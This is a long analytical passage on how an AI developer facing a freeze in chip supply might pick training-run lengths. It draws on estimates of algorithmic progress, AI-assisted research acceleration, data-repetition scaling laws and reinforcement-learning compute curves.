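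Misjudging algorithmic progress also causes a fairly small loss within Epoch AI's range of 2× to 6× a year. A developer that plans for 3× and trains for 10.9 months gets 9% less than it could have if the true rate is 2×, and 13% less if it is 6×. The loss becomes large only if progress slows a lot. At 1.5× a year, the same run falls 31% short of the best plan.

### If methods stop improving too

As g approaches zero, 1/g grows without limit. If the same chips and recipe are available on every date, waiting has no benefit and each day of delay loses a day of training. The developer should therefore start at once and train until the deadline. No finite run length is best, because a later deadline always allows more compute.

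A design freeze leads to the same answer, since the developer can add new chips as its budget grows. If the stock is shrinking, waiting stops helping even while methods are still improving, once the attrition rate d is at least as large as the rate of improvement g. At 9% attrition, this happens when methods improve by less than about 9.4% a year. At that attrition rate, even an endless run would do only as much work as the original stock could do in 11 years.

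### Deadlines, other uses for the chips, and fixed recipes

The formulas also work without a fixed deadline. The 1999 solution by Gottbrath and colleagues applies to a developer that wants to reach a certain level of effective compute as soon as possible, with better recipes in place of faster machines. If the target would take 30 months with today's recipe and a constant stock of chips, the best plan is to wait 11 months and then train for 10.9, which finishes after 22 months. If the target would take less than 10.9 months, the developer should start immediately, because anyone who starts the same job later on the same chips will finish later, even with a better recipe.

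A more serious problem is that the chips have other uses. In a stock freeze the developer already owns them, and electricity is a minor expense. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year to power an H100, which could earn more than $15,000 a year in rent. The main drawback of a longer run is therefore that the developer can't use those chips to serve customers or run experiments. Both uses become more valuable when chips are scarce. CNAS reports that Anthropic has tightened limits on the use of its Claude models at peak hours because it was short of computing power. For a developer in that position, the best run is shorter than 1/g, by an amount that depends on what the chips could earn elsewhere.

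The assumption of a fixed recipe works in the opposite direction. If a developer can adopt some improvements during a run, starting early locks in less of the old recipe. Suppose it could adopt half of algorithmic progress mid-run, measured on a logarithmic scale, and had to start a new run to get the other half. The formula for a growing stock applies here, with the improvements adopted mid-run taking the place of new chips, and the best length in a stock freeze would be 15 months.

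A hardware freeze might make recipes easier to update. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the article by Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that new chips change the best design for a model, because they come with more memory, faster connections or new number formats. The commenter thought that if chips stayed much the same and most innovation was in data, a developer could plan to keep training and upgrading a single model indefinitely. More generally, if either hardware or software stagnates, developers would keep their current models and put off a new run until the accumulated improvements justified its full cost. Capabilities would then advance in larger, less frequent jumps. The formulas could therefore underestimate the effect of a freeze, although this argument comes from a forum comment and not a measurement.

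### If new chips are expected to return

All these results assume that the freeze outlasts the run and that the developer knows it will. In a real crisis, the developer may not know how long the freeze will last. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This blocked exports from a region that supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. On 9 April, a day after a two-week ceasefire was announced, Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the ceasefire would hold, but it concluded that even a closure lasting many more months would probably not interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers could outbid other buyers for helium and energy.

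Estimates for Taiwan vary much more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A 20-month disruption would end within two training runs of the best length, while a 15-year one would outlast any run a developer might plan.

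Suppose first that the developer does know the date. Deliveries resume on that day and immediately double its computing power, and engineers can add the new chips to a run in progress. The run should still contain 10.9 months' worth of work at its starting speed, but for a run that starts before the return, each month after it counts as two. This gives the following plans. (These are calculations for algorithmic progress of 3× a year and a stock that stays constant before and after the doubling.)

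| Deadline | Best run length | Start if chips return in 12 months | Start if chips return in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| When chips return | 10.9 months | month 1.1 | month 13.1 |
| 3 months later | 7.9 months | month 7.1 | month 19.1 |
| 6 months later | 6 months | month 12 | month 24 |
| 12 months later | 10.9 months | month 13.1 | month 25.1 |

If chips return in 24 months, they come too late to help a developer whose deadline is 18 months away. That developer should start after about 7 months and train for 10.9. If chips return in 12 months, the developer should wait for them and train for only six months on the doubled stock. Expecting the freeze to end soon can therefore shorten the best run by more than the freeze lengthened it.

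A larger delivery makes the old chips even less useful. An export ban leaves factories elsewhere running, so once the ban ends the developer might be able to buy enough chips to reach the computing power it would have had without the ban. At the recent growth rate of 2.5× a year, its computing power would jump 2.5-fold after a 12-month freeze and 6.25-fold after 24 months. Starting a run before the ban ends would then make sense only if the deadline fell within 4.4 months after the end of a 12-month freeze, or within 1.7 months after the end of a 24-month one.

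If a war destroyed the factories, chips would return much more slowly. Building a new factory takes two to four years, sometimes longer, according to CNAS, and customers had booked all the capacity of TSMC's planned fourth plant in Arizona before construction began. A gradual return also changes the plan less than a sudden one. Even if the stock of chips then tripled every year, close to the growth rate CNAS reports for AI compute production, the best run length would fall only to 7.6 months.

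When the end of the freeze is uncertain, Sevilla and colleagues suggest avoiding long projects that tie up capital, a rule borrowed from portfolio theory. But a developer can start a run and abandon it later. Suppose again that the deadline is 18 months away and that chips might double in month 12. The developer could start in month 7, as if the doubling won't happen. If it doesn't, the finished run will have used as much effective compute as 21 months of training on today's chips and recipe. Waiting until month 12 would have given the developer only 18 months' worth.

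If the chips do arrive, continuing the run on the larger cluster yields 32, and moving a half-finished run to new chips may also take time. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, by people associated with EleutherAI, claims that GPT-4 took longer to train because OpenAI changed the hardware partway through. Scrapping the run and starting again with the newer recipe yields 36, the same as if the developer had waited all along. Starting early therefore wastes at most about five months of chip time, which the developer could otherwise have given to its customers or researchers.

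## Estimating how fast algorithms improve without new chips

In a stock freeze, the best run length is 10.9 months if algorithms keep improving 3× a year. Researchers measured that rate while developers were getting several times more compute every year. Some of them think progress would slow sharply once new chips stopped arriving, while other evidence suggests that AI systems are already speeding it up. The best run could last more than three years if progress slows enough, or about three months if it speeds up enough.

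### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers typically collect the training compute, release date, and score on some measure of capability for a set of past models. They can then pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it at successive dates, and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. Alternatively, they can fit a statistical model to the whole dataset.

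The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They analysed hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, has a similar figure of 3.5×. Two other studies from 2025, one by Ho and colleagues and one by Aaron Scher, gave much higher estimates.

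Epoch AI reviewed this evidence in its newsletter in February 2026. It prefers the term "software progress", which covers better data as well as better algorithms. Its best guess for the rate of progress is about 10× a year, counting all training compute, including the stages after pretraining.

| Estimate | Progress per year | Range | Best run in a stock freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 10.9 months |
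| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 9.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | 6.7 months |
| Epoch AI's review, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | 5.2 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 4.0 months |

(The last column is a calculation, and it assumes that the rate would continue through the freeze. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since some are 95% intervals and others 80%.)

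The ranges are this wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and models quickly reach the maximum score on most benchmarks. With so few data points, one odd pair of models can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that to a year gives a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Statistical models are less erratic, but they usually rely on the assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

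A simpler comparison gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates in its review that this amounts to algorithms improving 2× to 5× a year.

Much of the measured progress probably comes from better data. This makes little difference to the run-length formula, because a developer that waits gets better data too. The exception is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a developer building its largest model yet can't count on that reduction. Rates of progress that include distilled models are therefore too high for its purposes.

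The lowest estimate comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post whose author admits having no experience training language models. It argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably added up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. At that rate, the best run would last 46 months.

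The post checks this figure against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. It suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two are improvements to the training recipe. Together they give 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year, and at that rate the best length for a training run is 23 months. The split is the author's guess, but it shows how a large fall in cost can be consistent with fairly slow progress in recipes.

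### If new ideas depend on experiments

All these rates describe years of growing compute. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what happens when that growth slows. It has two equations:

capability = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find.

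If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Both parts of effective compute then depend on the supply of chips. If compute grows half as fast, capability also grows half as fast. The paper applies this to the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents reach month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

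The supporting evidence covers only the first equation. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, which hold the algorithm roughly constant, time horizon rose with training compute at nearly the same slope on a logarithmic scale in both families. This evidence doesn't test the second equation's assumption that research needs ever more chips. That assumption also rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress with a constant supply of compute.

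For a stock freeze, the long-run rule gives a growth rate of zero. But this doesn't mean that progress stops on the first day. With E constant and β equal to 1, the second equation says that researchers add the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Taking today's efficiency as 1 and the initial rate as g:

A(t) = 1 + g × t

At first this is as fast as before, but the percentage gain shrinks each year. The developer still wants to maximise efficiency at the start multiplied by training time, A(S) × (T − S), where T is now the number of years from the start of the freeze to the deadline. Setting the derivative to zero gives a rule that works for any path of progress:

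T − S = A(S) / A′(S)

The developer should start when the time left equals 1/g at the current rate of progress. For linear growth, this becomes:

L = T/2 + 1/(2g)

With g = ln 3 and a deadline three years after the freeze, the best length is 1.5 + 0.455 = 1.955 years, or about 23 months. That is more than twice the best length under steady 3× progress, which is 1/g, or 10.9 months. Unlike 1/g, the best length here depends on the deadline. It is 11.5 months for a deadline one year into the freeze, 17.5 months for two years and 35.5 months for five. If the deadline is less than 10.9 months away, the developer should start immediately.

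For other values of β, L = (β × T + 1/g) / (1 + β). With the three-year deadline, L is 19 months if β is 0.5 and 28 months if β is 2. The linear case is therefore a reasonable middle value, and the exact exponent matters less than whether progress slows at all.

A design freeze would slow progress less, because compute could still grow 1.7× a year as budgets rise. On a logarithmic scale, that is 58% of the recent 2.5× rate, so algorithmic progress would settle at about 1.9× a year instead of 3×. With these two growth rates, the design-freeze formula gives a best training run length of 13.7 months, compared with 8.9 months if algorithms had kept improving 3× a year.

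The paper's appendix adds human researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight and compute one third. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6× a year. If experimental compute were frozen, that growth would sustain progress of only about 1.35× a year in the long run. Keeping progress at 3× a year would require research labour to grow 5.6× a year. The 1.35× and 5.6× figures are calculated from the appendix's equation, with λ/β at its estimated value of 0.95. No company could hire that fast, so the outcome would depend on whether AI systems could supply the labour.

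### Gains that appear only at scale

Some algorithmic changes also give larger gains when a developer trains with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that most measured progress came from two such changes.

They first took a small modern Transformer, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each cut the compute needed by less than 2×. Together, the changes from an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer cut it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7×.

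Next, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they put the Transformer's advantage at 352×. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the balance between model size and data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed only 2.6. Together these factors multiply to about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

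A developer with frozen hardware already uses both changes. Suppose that neither would gain value at a constant scale and that only the remaining 2.6× comes from the normal flow of new ideas. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is 1.17× a year, which would make the best training run more than six years long. The developer should then start training immediately for almost any real deadline.

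This reading is too pessimistic because the 2.6× leaves out gains from better data and tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Gundlach and colleagues considered the published estimates for these, up to 3× and 1.68×, too uncertain to include. Adding both in full raises progress to about 1.5× a year and shortens the best run to 28 months. The study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning produced models that reason at length. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms alone. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger than their largest experiments.

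Their argument that measured progress depends on the baseline is harder to dismiss. In their example, developers train ever larger Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which means no progress against that baseline. A developer choosing a start date needs to compare next year's recipe with today's at the scale of the planned run, which most published estimates don't do.

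Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the study to estimate progress at constant compute. At 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given result halves in about 13 months instead of 7. If a developer could count on that rate, its best training run would last 18.8 months. But the Transformer accounts for almost all of this progress too, and without it the rate would be far lower.

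Forethought also gives a reason why progress could be faster than the historical record suggests. Each increase in scale may make new improvements possible, and researchers have had little time to look for those that work only at today's largest scale. During a freeze, developers would stay at that scale and could keep looking. Nobody knows how many such improvements exist.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some gains that depend on scale and some that don't. In experiments with small models, three scale-independent improvements together cut the compute needed by up to 3.5×. Methods designed for large models made the small ones worse, but this disadvantage disappeared as the models grew. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 20× to 50× from published results. They concluded that restricting hardware would slow progress but not stop it.

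One of the researchers, Henry Josephson, later estimated that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) also responds to an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven growth. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, since progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This suggests that poorly equipped laboratories would struggle, but a large developer in a stock freeze would still have the chips for such experiments.

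### How much compute did past ideas need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used in that paper's experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these required many chips for a short test. Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been unable to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. He concluded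 that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This count weights all innovations equally, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few mattered far more than the rest. It also omits failed experiments and later tests of whether an idea works at scale. But researchers who were short of chips would probably have designed experiments that needed less compute and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

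The compute requirements are also rising, by about 2.5× a year for innovations that needed a significant amount. On that trend, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which the developer in the first worked example could perform in three hours with its 100,000 B200s. At the same growth rate, the median wouldn't equal the compute of that developer's whole 120-day run until about 2035. A freeze lasting a few years would therefore not prevent a developer of this size from testing new ideas, though it would limit how many it could test.

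Barnett found that the Transformer took little compute to discover, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its value appeared only with much more compute. A freeze would stop old discoveries from becoming more valuable every year, so progress would depend on new ones that help at the present scale. This suggests that progress would slow but continue, which is closer to the linear case than to either 3× a year or a complete stop.

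### AI systems as researchers

Since late 2025, research at the leading laboratories has been speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for the assessment.

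*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers reduces the figure to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

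The index measures capability, which rises with both compute and better methods, so a doubling of its growth rate doesn't mean that algorithmic progress has doubled. Suppose the index tracks the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration training compute grew 5× a year and algorithms improved 3× a year. The combined continuous rate was then ln 5 + ln 3 = 2.71. If this rate rises by a factor of 1.4 and compute growth stays the same, algorithms must now be improving about 9× a year. Their logarithmic rate would have doubled from ln 3 to ln 9, shortening the best run in a stock freeze to 5.5 months. With METR's main figure of 1.9, algorithms would be improving 34× a year and the best run would last 3.4 months.

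OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that coding agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI cautioned that its available compute had also grown a lot and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these figures.

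OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures measure the supply of research labour and are only weak evidence of how much better the resulting recipes are.

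None of this evidence comes from a period when hardware had stopped improving. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The agents also need chips to run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. A year of such bills would rent about 560 H100s at $15,000 per chip, although list prices for AI services include a profit margin.

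Thomas Kwa, in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, estimated that coding agents had at least doubled what a researcher at Anthropic could do. One version of his rough calculation assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that code output has risen eightfold, which makes each researcher 2.8 times as productive. If labour has two thirds of the weight in research and compute stays constant, the overall research input doubles.

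That is a one-time gain, not a higher growth rate. In the linear model, it roughly doubles the initial g and shortens the best training run for a three-year deadline from 23 months to 21. To sustain exponential progress without new chips, AI systems would have to make researchers more productive every year.

Some observers expect algorithmic progress to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without human researchers) less than a year away. Such acceleration would make long training runs less useful. If the logarithmic rate of progress started at 3× a year and doubled annually, a developer with a two-year deadline should wait until the last 3.3 months to start training.

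### Choosing a run length under uncertainty

The table compares four run lengths for a deadline three years into a stock freeze. It gives the effective compute of each as a share of the best plan for that rate of progress. (These are calculations, and they assume that each run keeps its original recipe.)

| Run length | Linear progress, starting at a 3× rate | Steady 3× a year | Steady 9× a year |
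|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 41% | 82% | 100% |
| 10.9 months | 71% | 100% | 74% |
| 16 months | 90% | 92% | 43% |
| 23.5 months | 100% | 68% | 16% |

If the developer had to commit to a run length on the first day, 10.9 months would be the safest of the four options, with at least 71% of the maximum in every column. A developer that ruled out acceleration could do better with 16 months. The longest run is a poor choice without good evidence that progress has slowed.

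The developer can wait before it commits, because even the longest of these runs wouldn't start until 12.5 months into the freeze. By then, recipes would be 2.1 times as efficient as on the first day if progress were linear, 3.2 times at a steady 3× a year and 9.9 times at 9×. The developer can measure the gain by training models with the old and new recipes on the same number of chips. It should do this at the largest practical scale, since a small test could miss improvements that appear only in large models. If recipes had improved only about twofold, it should start the long run then. Otherwise, it should keep waiting until the time left falls to 1/g, where g is the latest measured rate.

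## Working out how much compute a longer run adds

Developers were lengthening their training runs long before anyone planned for a freeze in hardware progress, so past growth in training compute shows how much run length has contributed compared with chips.

### Where past growth came from

Epoch AI took models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute at the time, and fitted a separate trend to each factor.

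| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× |
| Run length | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74× to 4.62× |

On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and a quarter from faster chips. The three rates multiply to only 3.6× a year, because many models lack figures for some of the factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year. Utilisation also rose, by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left it out.

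The run-length trend is a little faster than the 1.4× a year for the largest language models since 2020. The compute trend is slower than the 5× a year for recent language models, but it matches the 4.2× a year that Epoch AI found at the frontier after 2018 in an older analysis.

In a design freeze, chips stop getting faster, but compute would still grow 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6× a year if the number of chips kept growing at its past rate of 1.69× a year and run length at its past rate of 1.53×. In a stock freeze, the number of chips also stops growing, so compute can grow at most 1.53× a year, through longer runs. If the stock shrinks by 9% a year, that limit falls to 0.91 × 1.53 = 1.4×.

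### Lengthening a four-month run

Suppose a developer in a stock freeze normally trains for four months. It could start on the same day, with the same chips, and train for one, two or three years instead. The table converts the extra compute into months of past growth with the formula 12 × ln(multiple) / ln 4.17. (These are calculations. They assume constant utilisation and ignore time lost to failures.)

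| Run length | Compute | Equivalent past growth | Finishes later by | Compute on the old trend by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1× | 0 months | 0 months | 1× |
| 12 months | 3× | 9 months | 8 months | 2.6× |
| 24 months | 6× | 15 months | 20 months | 11× |
| 36 months | 9× | 18 months | 32 months | 45× |

For the developer with 100,000 B200s, the four-month run uses about 10^27 FLOP, and the three longer runs use about 3 × 10^27, 6 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 FLOP.

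The 12-month run finishes eight months later than the short run but delivers nine months' worth of past growth, so it puts the developer slightly ahead of the old trend. Its length is also close to 10.9 months, the best length for a stock freeze with steady 3× algorithmic progress. The 24-month run ends up five months behind the old trend, and the 36-month run about 14 months behind.

The break-even point is a run of about 15 months. If the old trend is the 5× a year that Epoch AI now gives for frontier language models, the break-even point falls to 12.5 months, and the three long runs add only as much compute as 8, 13 and 16 months of growth. In either case, longer runs alone can replace new chips for about a year.

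### Why the gain doesn't repeat

A fixed stock of chips delivers compute in proportion to time. One more month adds 25% to a four-month run, 8% to a 12-month run and less than 3% to a 36-month run. The growth rate at length L is 1/L, so it falls towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas exponential growth needs a constant rate.

A developer that relies only on longer runs soon falls behind the old trend. Suppose the developer finishes a four-month run in month 4 and wants a model trained with 4.17 times as much compute a year later. That model needs 16.7 months of training, so to be ready in month 16, its run would have to start before the first one did. The next model, due in month 28, needs 70 months of training, so its run would have to start three and a half years before the first.

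Moving from four-month to 12-month runs increases compute only once. The first 12-month run gets three times the compute of a four-month run, and later 12-month runs get the same amount as the first. If the developer lengthened its runs gradually, at the past rate of 1.53× a year, it would take 2.6 years to get from four months to 12, and then this source of growth would be gone. Giving one run a larger share of the developer's chips is also a one-time gain, because the share can't exceed 100%.

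Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* shows the same effect at the frontier, without a hardware freeze. Frontier training compute had been growing 4.8× a year since 2020. For the 19 models with a known run length, Epoch AI calculated that the compute the same hardware would have delivered in exactly one year had grown only 3.2× a year. If both trends continue, the typical frontier run would last a full year by about March 2029. Allowing three-year runs would sustain the faster growth only until 2031, about two years longer.

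### Bigger models and more data

Three times the operations are useful only if the developer has something to spend them on. The usual guide is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain term by term:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data.

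Training compute is about 6 × N × D and the exponents α and β are nearly equal, so loss for a given amount of compute is lowest when N and D grow by about the same factor, the square root of the increase in compute. A 12-month run should therefore train a model with 1.7 times the parameters on 1.7 times the data. For 24 months the factor is 2.4, and for 36 months it is 3.

At the commonly used ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the developer's 10^27 FLOP would train a 2.9-trillion-parameter model on 58 trillion tokens. The 12-month run would train a 5-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens. These figures are for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and LongCat-2.0 were trained on 33 trillion and 35 trillion tokens.

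Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes constants that Epoch AI fitted to Hoffmann's original runs, with exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With these constants, tripling the compute lowers the part of the loss above E by 18%. Six times the compute lowers it by 27%, and nine times by 32%, so the first eight extra months lower the loss more than the following 24. These calculations extend the law far beyond the models used to fit it.

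### When fresh data run out

A developer short of chips may also be short of text, and a longer run gains almost nothing from text that people write while it is under way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 1.03× a year, compared with 4× for the compute that developers use for pretraining. At 3% a year, the supply of text takes about 19 years to grow by a factor of 1.7.

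Some developers will have text they didn't use in their shorter runs, but the others must repeat data. Each complete pass through the data is called an epoch. If the four-month run used all of its data once, the 12-month run takes 1.7 epochs, the 24-month run 2.4 and the 36-month run 3.

By the older rule of thumb, that much repetition is harmless. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating data for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as training on new data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that gains stayed worthwhile up to about 16 epochs and ended at 40.

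Newer experiments measure the cost more directly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs. They compared each run with a single pass over the same data and with an equally long run on fresh data. In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. With more epochs, the average value of the repeated tokens fell, and it reached half that of fresh ones at roughly this number of epochs:

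2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

At 20 tokens per parameter, that is 5.5 epochs. When the researchers fixed the amount of unique data in their fitted model, the best plan was to increase both the parameter count and the number of epochs. This worked up to five or six epochs, after which more compute made the result worse.

If model size and the number of epochs both grow 5.5-fold, compute grows about 30-fold. On that basis, the developer could train for ten years before running out of data.

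That is probably too optimistic at frontier scale. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for the penalty, meaning the extra loss compared with fresh data:

penalty = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The penalty depends only on ratios, so it is the same for a small developer and a large one, but the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow. If we combine this formula with the Chinchilla constants above and assume four bytes of text per token, the penalty would cancel about 40% of the gain from the 12-month run and all of it from the 36-month run. These percentages are very rough because the calculation extrapolates from models with a few hundred million parameters to models with several trillion, but they are still a reason not to plan a run of two or three years around the same text.

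Developers can reduce the penalty with stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so makes the model less likely to memorise its data. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. If the same reduction applied here, repetition would cancel only about 12% of the gain from a 12-month run and a third of the gain from a 36-month one.

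They also found that larger models work better than more epochs once compute is plentiful. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the ordinary Chinchilla law gives a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs. Their own law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and this model was clearly better at predicting new text. Chai and Xiong would stop enlarging the model at some point, but neither group's results support keeping its size fixed and only adding epochs.

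Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with limited data and unlimited compute. They worked mostly with 200 million tokens. With the standard recipe, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. After they tuned the weight decay, raising it to as much as 30 times the usual value, performance improved steadily with model size. They then trained several models separately on the same data and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Their best ensemble, of five models, matched what the standard recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times as much data. They estimated that even larger ensembles of larger models could raise this figure to at most 5.17.

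Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but the researchers distilled one made up of eight models into a single small model and kept 83% of the improvement. Ensembling could suit a developer in a stock freeze, because the developer could train the members one after another on the same chips. However, the evidence comes from very small models, and the largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 of the number DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from regularisation with random masking, equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique data.

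### Spending the extra time on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends less on fresh text, though the developer still needs suitable problems and a reliable way to grade the answers.

The largest public study of how it scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

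gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In their longest experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, repeatedly using the same mathematics problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the second half. So a developer can often tell partway through a stable run whether doubling its length would be worthwhile.

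How much a longer run adds depends on how close the model already is to the ceiling. With B set to 1 for simplicity, if four months of reinforcement learning have produced half of the possible gain, 12 months would produce 75%, 24 months 86% and 36 months 90%. If the first four months had produced 90%, tripling the time would add only six percentage points.

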